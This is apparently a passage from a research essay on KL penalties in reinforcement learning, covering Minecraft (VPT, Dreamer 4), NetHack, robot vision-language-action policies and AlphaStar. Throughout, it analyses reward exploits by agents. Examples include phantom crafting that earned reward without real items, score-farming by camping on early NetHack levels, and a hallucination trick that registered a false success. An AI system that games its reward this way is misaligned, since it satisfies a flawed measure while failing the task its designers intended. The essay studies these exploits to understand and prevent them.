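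Hafner and colleagues don't specify which unreasonable behaviors they had in mind, but an agent can exploit errors in the reward model or in the imagined world, where inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time. A constant weight and a reverse penalty are both suited to preventing such exploits. Retaining skills depends mostly on other measures. Reinforcement learning updates only two small output networks, for the policy and the value function, and leaves the rest frozen. Hafner and colleagues note that if the whole network is trained, the original prediction losses have to continue alongside the penalty to preserve what it learned. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), which also attempts the diamond task with a world model, similarly combines a behavior-cloning loss with its reinforcement learning losses in one objective, so imitation continues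 alongside learning from reward.

Dreamer 4's algorithm also restrains the policy by basing updates on whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not on how much. A greatly overestimated reward therefore changes the policy no more than a small, correct one, as long as both exceed expectations. The first section's formula, in which an exploit's probability grows exponentially with its reward, doesn't apply here, and Dreamer 4's penalty weight of 0.3 isn't comparable with VPT's 0.2.

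Training in imagination improved the agent's results in the real game. Over 1,000 episodes, it made iron pickaxes 29.0% of the time, up from 16.9% for the cloned policy, and found diamonds in 0.7%, up from none. So it did not mainly learn to exploit errors in its own models. Hafner and colleagues compare Dreamer 4 with several cloned agents, but not with a version trained without the penalty. That run would have been more informative than VPT's, because the setup already provides both a proxy reward (points earned in imagination) and something close to the true reward (success in the real game).

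## Minecraft: a reward exploit learned while the penalty was on

VPT agents earned reward when items appeared in their inventory, and one agent learned to make items appear there without crafting them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the exploit in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them, and list it as newly documented. The 2022 paper on VPT doesn't mention it, although Jeff Clune is an author of both.

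Minecraft has a recipe book, a menu in which the player clicks on an item and the game puts the materials for it into a crafting grid. If the player clicks and then closes the inventory before the grid fills, the item can still appear in the inventory. The game records no crafting and takes no materials, and the player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it as obtained. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent that started from the foundation model earned its reward for a crafting table this way. A player has to place a real table on the ground before making a wooden pickaxe, so an agent with only the unusable table can't go any further.

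Mojang, Minecraft's developer, has confirmed a similar fault. Its bug tracker entry *In the survival inventory, when putting something into the crafting field* describes a "ghost item" that appears when a player completes a recipe and closes the inventory in the same frame. The entry recommends lowering the frame rate to 10 per second to reproduce the bug. VPT's modified game ran at 20 steps per second, well below the usual 60 to 100 frames. This may not be the same bug, because VPT's agents can't click and press the inventory key in a single step, but it makes the reported exploit easier to believe.

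### How we know about the penalty

Dharna and colleagues don't discuss the KL penalty. The evidence that it was on comes from an appendix to the 2022 paper by Baker and colleagues, which lists the settings for their reinforcement learning runs. Those settings apply to every run except the one that started from random weights and the one that started from the early-game model without a penalty, so the run from the foundation model had the same decaying penalty as the agent that made diamond pickaxes.

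It isn't clear from the story when in training the agent learned the trick. Crafting tables come early in the sequence, so the coefficient was probably still close to its starting value of 0.2. But the two accounts conflict, as discussed below, and the story may not be about the run in the paper. If the agent learned the trick in an unpublished trial, the settings could have been different. The coefficient was 0.4 in the preliminary runs that Baker and colleagues describe.

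### What a few clicks cost

The penalty compares probabilities of keypresses and mouse movements. An agent crafting normally from the recipe book opens the inventory, moves the cursor, clicks on a recipe, takes the item and closes the inventory. The exploit uses the same actions but closes the inventory too soon. Only the timing is unusual, possibly for just one of the 12,000 frames in an episode.

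A calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how little this adds to the divergence. Suppose that in the frame after a click on a recipe, the reference policy closes the inventory 2% of the time and the trained policy closes it 80% of the time, and that in every other frame the two policies differ only about as much as a 50% chance of pressing a key differs from a 57% chance.

| Where the policies differ | Frames | Forward KL per frame | Total over the episode |
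|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the inventory too soon | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slight differences everywhere else | 11,999 | 0.01 | About 120 |

The trick accounts for little more than 1% of the total. A researcher who watched only the overall divergence would not notice it.

That doesn't by itself explain why the agent learned the trick, since the reward is also concentrated in a few frames. Learning depends on how the penalty in that frame compares with the reward. At a coefficient of 0.2, the penalty is 0.3 and a crafting table earns 1 point, so the agent would still gain from the trick. VPT's training rescales rewards, however, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

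The forward direction makes this worse because it penalizes new behavior only lightly. If the reference policy closed the inventory at that moment only one time in a million, the forward divergence would rise from 1.5 to 1.6, while the reverse divergence would rise from 2.6 to 10.6. At the same coefficient, the reverse penalty would be about 2 points, more than the reward for the table. So a reverse penalty might have blocked the trick if human players almost never close the inventory at that moment, but it would have been much less effective if they sometimes do, for instance because they change their minds.

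### Two accounts of how far the agent got

The two papers disagree about what happened to the agent that started from the foundation model. Baker and colleagues write that it reached iron ore and furnaces, averaged about 13 points, and got no further, probably because the foundation model was so unlikely to smelt iron. Dharna and colleagues write that the agent failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, "one of the easier tools" in the game. They report the researchers' hypothesis that phantom crafting was the main reason.

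The reward is evidence against the second version, at least for the run in the 2022 paper. Suppose the trick worked for every crafted item that doesn't need iron. Planks, sticks, a table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and a furnace would then earn 6 points and torches another 2, which makes 9 with the 1 point for real logs. The remaining 4 points would have to come from cobblestone, coal and iron ore, which an agent normally needs a working pickaxe to mine. Hafner and colleagues did see the early-game model, without any reinforcement learning, pick up a little stone and iron from exploding monsters and from chests. But such accidents are unlikely to supply 4 points in an average episode, so the agent must have made real tables and pickaxes fairly often.

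The additional results at the end of Baker and colleagues' appendix cover the early-game run without the penalty and compare the early-game and house-building models. They include nothing further on the run from the foundation model, so they don't settle the matter. Elsewhere in the appendix, Baker and colleagues use the abandoned crafting table, not this trick, as their example of a misleading reward.

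*STEVE-1* (2023), which trained VPT models to follow text instructions, compared several sets of VPT weights as starting points. The agent's weights, which came from reinforcement learning on the foundation model, worked best, with noticeably better crafting and tree chopping. This suggests that the agent had learned some real crafting, but the evidence is weak because the further training could have repaired the skill.

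The story may describe an earlier run or an early stage of the published one. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent will abandon the trick once it can reach more valuable items often enough. The retelling may also be imprecise. It describes VPT using reinforcement learning to build houses and run farms, but the 2022 paper reports it only for the diamond pickaxe. The collection prints researchers' own words as block quotations, and this story has none.

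More speculatively, the agent in the 2022 paper may have been making phantom furnaces, which would make both accounts partly right. It never smelted anything in its furnaces. Phantom furnaces would have earned the reward but been useless for smelting, so the results would look just as Baker and colleagues describe. However, players make furnaces at a crafting table, and the 2026 account describes the trick only in the inventory. Neither paper reports whether the trick also works at a table.

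### A better starting policy is not the same as a penalty

Dharna and colleagues report that the agent that started from the early-game model avoided the exploit. They hypothesize that this model had a stronger tendency to gather materials and craft properly, so the agent could make real tables, use them to reach more valuable items, and learn that crafting properly earned more reward.

The early-game model had seen no new examples of honest crafting, because its second round of cloning used about 3,000 hours of video from the 70,000 hours on which the foundation model had already trained. The extra round only made early-game behavior more frequent. At the rates measured before reinforcement learning, the foundation model would make a table about once in 32 ten-minute episodes and the early-game model about once in 13. Hafner and colleagues later found a similar gap, with tables in 1.7% of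 hour-long episodes for the foundation model and 4.7% for the early-game model. It is hard to say whether a difference of this size decides which method an agent learns first, because that would also depend on how often each model found the trick by chance, which neither paper reports.

Both agents had the penalty, so its presence can't explain why only one of them learned the exploit. To measure the penalty's effect, an experimenter would need to train each agent both with and without it.

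| Starting policy | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Phantom crafting, by the 2026 account; average reward about 13, by the 2022 paper | Not reported |
| Early-game model | No phantom crafting; average reward about 25 | Stuck at crafting tables; average reward no more than about 4 |

The missing run might have shown that the penalty made phantom crafting less common, more common, or neither. The penalty could have made it more common because the foundation model seldom crafts anything, so pulling the agent back toward that model does little to help it learn to craft items legitimately.

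Even the two penalized runs differ in more than their starting point, because each run's starting policy is also the reference for its penalty. An agent that starts from the early-game model is more likely to craft a real table in its first episodes, and this would be true without any penalty. The penalty then keeps pulling the agent toward a policy that crafts real tables. A run that started from the early-game model but used the foundation model as its reference would separate these two effects, and so would the reverse.

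The last cell of the table shows that the early-game agent without the penalty stopped at crafting tables, which is where an agent with phantom tables would get stuck. If its tables were phantoms, removing the penalty allowed an exploit, and VPT's best-known evidence for skill retention is partly evidence for exploit suppression. This is conjecture. The early-game model could already make real tables, and Dharna and colleagues say the trick did not occur in training from that model, but they don't say whether this includes the run without the penalty.

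### Why the rewards don't reveal the exploit

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can decrease the true reward. In VPT, both the proxy and true rewards were lower for the agent that reportedly learned the trick, whereas usually the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. That agent earned about half as much proxy reward as the one that didn't learn the trick, and it never made a diamond pickaxe. Both measures would also be lower if the agent had lost a skill.

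This happens because the trick earns reward early but limits what the agent can earn later. A phantom table earns 1 point, only once, while a real table earns 1 point and gives access to as many as 20 more before the first diamond. The policy with the highest total reward would therefore craft real tables, with or without a penalty, so the formula in the first section, which gives the best policy under a penalty, can't explain the trap. The explanation must be the order in which the agent learns. Until it can do something useful with a real table, a phantom one earns just as much and uses no wood.

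VPT's training settings also favor early rewards, because a discount factor of 0.999 makes a reward count for 0.1% less with each frame of delay. Skilled players make a crafting table after about 970 actions, wooden tools after 1,390 and stone tools after 2,790. At that pace, when the agent is choosing how to get its table, a point for the wooden pickaxe counts for about 0.66 and a point for the stone pickaxe for about 0.16. A reward five minutes away counts for almost nothing. The reward curves in the 2022 paper show the total reward for an episode, so a choice that looks reasonable under the discounted reward can still lower them.

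VPT's modified game returned both its own statistics and the contents of the inventory, which made a better check possible. Since the game doesn't count phantom crafting as crafting, a table in the inventory with no matching crafting event would have revealed the exploit. The same data could have been used to run a control in which the agent was rewarded for crafted items only when the game recorded that it had crafted them. If the agent from the foundation model had then learned to smelt iron, the exploit would have been the obstacle. If it had still stopped at the furnace, Baker and colleagues' original explanation would look much stronger.

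## NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a simulated robot arm: controlled studies of forgetting

No one measured forgetting in the VPT runs. Wołczyk and colleagues measured it using NetHack (a dungeon game), Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari platform game) and a simulated robot arm. During training, they started agents in the later parts of a task and checked whether the agents could still do those parts. Their results are good evidence that practicing one part of a task can destroy a skill needed in another, and that a penalty can prevent this. They weren't looking for reward exploits, but the NetHack results contain some evidence about those too.

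### How practice on early states erases later skills

Updates on CLOSE states, which occur near the start of a task, can damage behavior in FAR states because the agent isn't yet collecting data there that would correct the damage. In ordinary supervised learning, the network would keep training on both kinds of state because the dataset is shuffled.

Wołczyk and colleagues identify two situations where this forgetting happens. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy never learned how to act in the CLOSE states. For example, a robot may know how to pick up an object but must first open a drawer, which it has never done. In an imperfect cloning gap, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert and rarely gets far into the task.

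A toy agent with two adjustable numbers, w and b, shows the interference directly. It has to walk right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It moves right with probability σ(w·o + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the observation o is −c on the way out and c on the way back. Pretraining covers only the walk home. The agent can learn to go left through a negative weight w, which also sends it right on the way out, or through a negative bias b, which sends it left on both walks. If it relies on the bias, it has to raise b to reach the apple, and it then loses the ability to walk home. Forgetting was worse when c was small, which makes pretraining rely more on the bias, and when the apple was farther away, which delays the first walk home.

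An even smaller example shows where such training can end up. The agent moves between two states, and a single number θ determines its whole policy. In the first state it moves on with probability θ, and in the second it stays with probability f(θ). Moving on earns 1 point, as does each step of staying in the second state. Staying in the first state earns r₀, and falling back from the second earns r₁. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of starting in the first state is

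v(θ) = [θ + r₀(1 − θ)(1 − γf) + γθr₁(1 − f)] / [(1 − γ)(1 − γf + γθ)]

and the highest possible value is 10.

For the coverage gap, f is 2|θ − 0.5|, r₀ is 0 and r₁ is −1. Pretraining in the second state alone leaves θ at 0, so the agent always stays in the second state but never leaves the first. Setting θ to 1 would be perfect in both states. Gradient training from 0 stops at 0.11, where the value is 2.22 and the agent stays in the second state only 78% of the time, because raising θ to help the agent leave the first state also makes it more likely to leave the second.

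For the cloning gap, ε is 0.05, r₀ is 0.99, r₁ is 0, and f is 1 − εθ/(1 − ε/2) up to θ = 1 − ε/2 and 2θ − 1 above that. (The appendix's text swaps the two formulas for f, but its figure pairs them as here, which reproduces the stated values.) The expert has θ = 1. A copy that starts at θ = 0.95 drifts away from the expert and settles at 0.08, where it mostly stays in the first state. The value there is 9.93, so the agent loses almost all of the expert's behavior but very little reward. By the same formulas, a copy that started at 0.98 would have returned to 1.

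Neither two-state example can show how a penalty helps, because each has only one parameter, and anything that holds the agent's behavior fixed in the second state also holds it fixed in the first. A large network can more easily learn one thing without losing another, if something restrains how it changes.

### Penalties on visited states, stored states and weights

Wołczyk and colleagues compared three penalties, each added to the training loss with its own coefficient.

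| Penalty | Formula |
|---|---|
| Kickstarting | Average of KL(π₀ ‖ π) over states that the agent now visits |
| Stored-state penalty | Average of KL(π₀ ‖ π) over states saved from pretraining |
| Weight penalty | Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ⁰ − θᵢ)², over all weights i |

Kickstarting is nearly the same as VPT's penalty, since it uses the forward direction on visited states and, in NetHack, a decaying coefficient. It needs a frozen copy of the pretrained network but no old data. However, it can't protect behavior in FAR states until the agent reaches them.

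The stored-state penalty, which Wołczyk and colleagues call behavioral cloning, trains the network from the first update to reproduce its old behavior in FAR states. The agent can still change its behavior in states that the stored data don't cover.

In the weight penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, θᵢ⁰ is the pretrained value of weight i, and Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how strongly the pretrained policy's output depends on that weight. Changing weights that have little effect on the output therefore adds little penalty. For small changes, the weight penalty is roughly a stored-state KL penalty that ignores interactions between weights.

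For the robot arm, they also tried putting old experience in 10% of the memory from which the algorithm draws its training data. They did not apply any of the penalties to the value function.

### NetHack: the score doubles with a penalty and collapses without one

A NetHack player descends through more than 50 randomly generated dungeon levels to retrieve an amulet, then climbs back out. Death ends the game for good. Wołczyk and colleagues trained their agent on one character type, the human monk, and rewarded increases in the game's own score.

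The pretrained NetHack policy came from Tuyls and colleagues, who trained a network of 33 million parameters to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written bot, on 115 billion steps of its play. The network scored 5,218, the best result for a neural network at the time, but it rarely left the first level. AutoAscend goes deeper much more often, so this is an imperfect cloning gap in which the first level is CLOSE and everything below it is FAR.

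The table gives averages over 1,000 games played with the final version of each agent.

| Training | Score | Dungeon level | Experience level | Gold | Turns survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 776 | 1.06 | 4.07 | 5 | 6,696 |
| From the cloned policy, no penalty | 647 | 1.02 | 2.73 | 9 | 7,756 |
| With the weight penalty | 3,976 | 1.41 | 6.29 | 217 | 16,725 |
| With the stored-state penalty | 7,610 | 1.70 | 7.30 | 582 | 22,895 |
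| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 | 7.73 | 857 | 24,436 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty erased almost everything the agent had learned from cloning, leaving it slightly worse than an agent that had started from random weights. The weight penalty reduced the forgetting, but its agent still scored lower than the cloned policy had before reinforcement learning. Only the agents trained with the two KL penalties improved on the cloned policy. The kickstarted agent reached 50,000 points in some games but finished near 1,000 in many others.

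Bad early value predictions are a much less likely cause of the collapse here than in VPT's comparison, because Wołczyk and colleagues trained the value function for 500 million steps, with the rest of the network frozen, before changing the policy. But they turned off the entropy bonus in the penalized runs, so the runs without the penalty also had a small bonus for random behavior. A policy that depends on long, precise sequences of keypresses might be sensitive to that bonus.

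To measure forgetting directly, they had AutoAscend play until it first entered a chosen level, then saved the game, collecting 200 saves for each level. Every 25 million steps of training, they had their agents play on from these saves. On level 4, kickstarting and the stored-state penalty consistently improved the score that agents added from there, while the weight penalty helped only for a time. An agent training without a penalty almost never reaches level 4, so they could not have measured its skill there from ordinary play.

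The second set of saves came from Sokoban, an optional branch where the player pushes boulders into pits. Solving it earns no immediate points but gives access to equipment that is valuable later. The agent without a penalty forgot how to solve it. Kickstarting also preserved the skill poorly, because the agent meets no Sokoban levels early in training, so the penalty never applies there. The stored-state penalty preserved the skill by continuing to train the agent on states from AutoAscend's solutions.

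Yet kickstarting produced the better player. In ordinary games, its agent filled an average of 0.04 pits and the stored-state agent 0.00, presumably because the stored-state agent so rarely got deep enough to find Sokoban. For a flawed copy of an expert, keeping good behavior in the states the agent currently visits seems to have mattered more than preserving a skill it rarely used. Wołczyk and colleagues also point out that some forgetting is desirable, and that no one yet has a good way to tell which behaviors an agent should keep.

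### Later rooms and later subtasks

The other two environments test the coverage gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a temple full of traps, and rewards are rare. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onward, then trained it on the whole game from Room 1. During this second stage, they also started it in Room 7 and counted a success if it earned a reward, picked up a new item or left by a different exit.

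Without a penalty, the success rate in Room 7 fell considerably while the agent practiced the earlier rooms. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to the pretrained level. With the stored-state penalty or the weight penalty, the success rate stayed nearly constant. The stored-state penalty also gave the highest game score, and the agent trained with it explored a wider variety of rooms. This penalty also improved the score in every repeat of the experiment with pretraining from other rooms, although it did not prevent the initial drop when pretraining started at Room 14.

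The robot arm had to complete four subtasks in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do the last two perfectly and had never practiced the first two. With the stored-state penalty, the arm eventually completed all four in 80% of episodes. Without a penalty, it learned no faster than an arm that started from random weights.

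The network lost the skill quickly. After 100,000 steps, it still gave high probability to some of the right actions in the last subtask, but its success rate there had already dropped to zero. After 500,000 steps, it gave low probability to the old actions everywhere. When it later relearned the subtask, it found a different solution, so it had not kept the old skill intact until the arm reached the right state.

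The arm lost more of the benefit of pretraining when more unfamiliar subtasks came first, except with the stored-state penalty. Wołczyk and colleagues measured how much pretraining sped up learning of the old subtasks, on a scale where 0 means no faster than a random start and 1 means perfect from the start. For pushing an object around a wall, an arm without a penalty scored 0.18 after one unfamiliar subtask and 0.00 after four. With the weight penalty, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.62, while with the stored-state penalty it rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Even 100 stored samples preserved most of the benefit, though with a larger drop at the start.

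The most convincing control kept the same pretraining, subtasks and algorithm but reversed the order, putting the two familiar subtasks before the unfamiliar ones. In this order, the arm trained without a penalty forgot nothing and did as well as the penalized ones, or slightly better. If unstable updates at the start of reinforcement learning had been the main cause of forgetting, they should have damaged the skills here too. The arm lost its old skills in the original order because it spent a long time away from the states where it needed them.

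Kickstarting was the best penalty for NetHack, but it failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and on the simulated robot arm, even though all three experiments concern forgetting. It failed there because the reference policy had never learned the early states.

The robot task also had an exploit that the designers noticed in advance. The arm earned reward at every step until it finished a subtask, so a policy could have earned more by hovering near success without finishing. Wołczyk and colleagues changed the reward so that an arm that finished early received 1.5 times what it would have collected in the remaining time. Because they removed the exploit beforehand, the robot experiments can't show whether a penalty would have prevented it.

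### The NetHack score as a flawed reward

The NetHack score was not fixed in this way. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software for training agents on the game, warns that expert players can win while keeping the score low. It still recommends the score as a sensible measure of early progress, because the score rises as players go deeper, kill monsters and collect gold.

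In a competition the following year, many teams "optimised in-game score at the expense of progressing into the dungeon", according to *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). Several entries, including two of the leading neural ones, seem to have deliberately kept their characters on the first level. This protected weak characters from dangerous monsters, but it probably also explains why so many of them starved, since food runs out on a level already explored. Fighting still earns points there, and one team reported that it accounted for most of their score. *MaestroMotif* (2024) likewise notes that an agent can get a very high score by staying on early levels and killing weak monsters.

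People designed those strategies, so the competition shows that the score rewards camping, but not that agents learn to camp through reinforcement learning. *MaestroMotif* comes closer to testing whether they do. In that paper, agents trained to maximize the score collected plenty of points but rarely did anything experienced players would regard as progress. An agent trained on both a task reward and the score reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch near the top of the dungeon, in 3.2% of games and never reached the Oracle's level further down. *MaestroMotif*'s own agent, which combines separately rewarded skills, reached the Mines in 46% of games and the Oracle's level in 29%. Agents trained to imitate an expert score-maximizer also rarely made meaningful progress.

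Wołczyk and colleagues' data suggest that the penalty did not need to keep the agent from camping on the first level to farm weak monsters. An agent that had learned to do this would have gained points and experience, but the agent without a penalty lost most of its points and finished at experience level 2.73, below the 4.07 of the agent that started from random weights. It stayed on the first level because it played badly. The proxy reward and the measures of real progress both fell, which is the pattern the first section describes for a lost skill.

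The penalized agents did not get their extra points by camping more, either. Kickstarting led in score, depth, gold and new areas explored. Wołczyk and colleagues conclude from such results that the score is a reliable proxy for progress. That is reasonable for the agents they compared, but all of them were very far from winning. An average depth of 2.66 out of more than 50 levels is little evidence of whether score and progress would still rise together under stronger optimization. Even among these agents, the two did not always match. The agent with the weight penalty had about half the score of the stored-state agent but did better on a measure of finding staircases.

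The reference policy also gives reason to doubt that this penalty could suppress camping. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the AutoAscend bot stays on the first level until it reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) found two kinds of game in the bot's records, one where it spends a very long time on the first level and never goes much further, and one where it descends rapidly, as far as level 11. Gaining experience before facing stronger monsters can be sensible preparation, but the bot's designers were also competing on score.

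A policy cloned from AutoAscend therefore camps too, and a penalty for departing from that policy does nothing to discourage camping. The kickstarted agent's average experience level of 7.73 is just below the level at which AutoAscend would stop camping. The agent's long games and shallow average depth suggest that it kept much of the bot's caution. It still went deeper than its reference policy. The penalty may have hindered this, or it may have helped by keeping the agent alive long enough to learn how to descend.

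Keeping skills can sometimes make exploits easier to find. *Motif* (2023) describes a NetHack example that Dharna and colleagues include in their collection. The agent had two rewards, one from a language model's judgments of good play and one for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. It learned to survive for thousands of turns, kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which made it hallucinate. It then avoided attacking a nearby monster until the monster appeared to it as the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. An agent trained only on the Oracle reward never found the trick, apparently because it could not survive that long. A penalty that preserves general competence could therefore help an agent find such an exploit, unless the penalty also made eating the mold or sparing the monster unlikely.

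More recent work on NetHack often reports a second measure alongside the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on the score but also evaluates their progress by how often human players who got that far went on to win. Repeating Wołczyk and colleagues' comparison with that measure and a reference policy that doesn't camp would test much more directly whether the penalty suppresses exploits.

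### Robot policies built on vision-language models

Many robot policies now start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. Designers train it on demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, then often improve it with reinforcement learning. Some designers penalize departure from the demonstration-trained policy at this stage, mostly to make learning faster or steadier, while others omit the penalty.

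*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* has one of the clearer comparisons. It fine-tunes OpenVLA, a robot model, on simulated object-handling tasks by training only a small added module. The penalty is a forward KL on visited states, as in kickstarting. Its coefficient stays at 0.6 for 100,000 steps, then falls steadily to zero by step 300,000. The table gives success rates on familiar tasks and on tasks with new objects, instructions or starting conditions.

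| Training | Steps | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | None | 82% | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 2 million | 92% | 77% |
| Started from the demonstration-trained policy, no penalty | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| KL penalty toward the demonstration-trained policy | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
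| Imitation of stored demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% |

The fourth row, the one to compare with NetHack, shows a policy that started with the demonstrated skills and then trained without a penalty. It improved slowly and did not collapse. Freezing most of the network may have protected it, and the paper cites work by Hancock and colleagues in which training only a small module preserved a vision-language model's abilities. The tasks are also only 80 steps long, so the robot doesn't spend long in early states before it needs its later skills.

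The penalized run started from a model with only a brief warm-up on demonstrations, not from the demonstration-trained policy. The penalty pulled it toward a better policy that it had never matched, so its advantage over the fourth row can't come from preventing the loss of skills learned from the full demonstrations. Instead, the robot learned new skills through the penalty, and training on the reward then improved them. Keeping the coefficient at 0.6 throughout gave 86% and 75%, a little worse than letting it fade. A starting coefficient of 0.1 gave 68% and 52%, worse than no penalty at all, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. Most results come from two training runs, and some from only one.

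These experiments rewarded the agent for increasing its task progress, not for remaining in a state it had already achieved. This removed one obvious way to collect points repeatedly, much as Wołczyk and colleagues' adjustment did, so the penalty had fewer exploits to prevent.

Several other robot projects keep some form of anchor for stability. *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that staying close to a reference matters when a policy takes many training steps on the same data, which is the step-limiting benefit described in the first section. The reference is then usually the policy that collected the data. *VLAW* (2026) shows that its method, which imitates good actions more heavily than bad ones, approximates the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. In *RL Token* (2026), a small network adjusts the movements that a large pretrained model proposes, and a penalty on the size of the adjustment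 stabilizes learning. Because the small network might simply copy the proposals, the method hides them from it in some of the training examples.

*VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds an imitation term to steady reinforcement learning's updates, which can be noisy. The set of demonstrations to imitate starts with an expert's. The method then adds the robot's own successes if they are no longer than the longest expert demonstration, using speed as a proxy for quality. If the robot found a quick way to register a success without doing the task properly, the imitation term would start teaching it that shortcut.

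*Beyond Imitation*, by contrast, keeps training stable with clipping instead of a penalty. It freezes the layers that process images and the first of the layers that plan the robot's path. This protects the robot's perception more than its behavior, but leaves the policy free to adapt where it needs to. *VLA-OPD* (2026) instead avoids the noisy reward. Its robot chooses its own actions, and a teacher model corrects each one through a reverse KL. The paper reports high success rates without catastrophic forgetting and argues that a forward KL drives the policy's randomness to extremes in unfamiliar states. Wołczyk and colleagues had good results with a forward KL, but their reference was a copy of the starting policy, not a separate teacher.

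In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), researchers cloned a policy from expert demonstrations and trained it further inside a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings. Without an imitation term to anchor it to the expert's behavior, the policy had very low success rates. The researchers suggest that the tasks leave little room for error, so a policy that strays from the expert's behavior no longer finds successful attempts to learn from. The imitation term helped, but a different design worked better, in which the pretrained robot model keeps supplying the basic movements and reinforcement learning only adds corrections.

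The researchers attribute the result to a form of skill loss, but an exploit could produce the same success rates. A learned simulation has errors, so a policy trained inside it can learn actions that succeed only there. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would need to test the policy trained without the imitation term in both the learned simulation and the real task. If it did well in the simulation but badly in the real task, the imitation term was keeping the policy away from the simulation's errors.

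A robot's success rate doesn't always show whether a departure from its demonstrations is a good solution or an exploit. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, 2025) reports a behavior called "pushcut", in which the robot pushes an object instead of grasping it as in the demonstrations. This is a good solution that imitation missed if the designers only wanted the object moved, but an exploit if they wanted it lifted, perhaps because the real object would tip over. A KL penalty toward the demonstrations would discourage the push equally in both cases.

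## StarCraft, Diplomacy and driving: staying close to human play

The Minecraft, NetHack and robot agents all trained alone. In StarCraft, Diplomacy and traffic, success also depends on what other players or drivers do. Researchers usually train agents for these settings through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play needs no human players, and the copies improve along with the agent. But it can leave the agent with only a few strategies, or with habits that work among its copies and fail with people. Researchers have addressed both problems by penalizing agents for departing from human play.

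### StarCraft: keeping many strategies in use

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, put up buildings and raise armies to destroy each other's bases. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar, an agent that DeepMind built for the game. They first trained it to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, which already made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then started from this supervised policy, with a KL penalty for departing from it. (VPT's penalty in Minecraft borrowed from this one.)

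The main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for delay. Vinyals and colleagues chose it to match the true goal of winning, and it leaves little to exploit. They used the penalty to help the agent explore and to preserve a variety of strategies. In their example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units tries building aircraft, uses them clumsily and loses more often, so the reward discourages the attempt. Random actions are very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen steps needed to win with aircraft. The human games contain such sequences, and the penalty keeps them in the agent's repertoire.

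In some games the agent also received extra reward for following a plan sampled from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed the first 20 buildings and units. To compare these uses of human data, Vinyals and colleagues added them one at a time in a smaller version of the experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races. They rated each agent by Elo, a scale computed from match results, on which a bot that never acts scores 0 and the strongest built-in bot they tested scores 603.

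| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human plans | 1,540 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved. The penalty added another 380. AlphaStar's training loss also included an entropy bonus, so the run without the penalty presumably still rewarded random behavior. That supports Baker and colleagues' argument about Minecraft that random actions are a poor way to explore a long game.

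These ratings come close to a true measure because the test opponents included agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. An agent with only one good plan should do badly against such a mix. But the experiment doesn't show how many strategies each agent had left, so we can't tell a loss of variety from slow or unstable learning. The complete AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's public server, but people didn't play against the version without the penalty.

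### How self-play narrows a policy

Self-play makes collapse more likely because the agent's copies determine which skills are useful. If none of them builds aircraft, the agent gains nothing by knowing how to shoot aircraft down. The reward doesn't reveal the problem either, because two identical players win equally often. In a game like StarCraft, the average reward against an exact copy is zero whether the agent is a grandmaster or a beginner who knows one strategy.

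An agent can also go around in circles, learning a strategy that beats its current one, then another that beats the new one, until it returns to the first. To measure this, Vinyals and colleagues took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. It was 46% for an agent that played only its latest version and 71% for one that spent half its games on past versions, mostly those it found hardest to beat. The two had nearly the same Elo, 1,519 and 1,540. The second agent is the one in the last row of the table, so both presumably had the penalty for departing from human play. If so, the penalty did not stop the first agent from forgetting how to beat its past versions, and more varied opponents helped much more.

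Letting an agent act faster can also narrow its play. Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to at most 22 separate actions in five seconds, to keep its speed roughly human. Removing the limit lowered its Elo from 1,540 to 1,392. They suggest that the faster agent may have spent its training perfecting control of individual units and learned fewer strategies.

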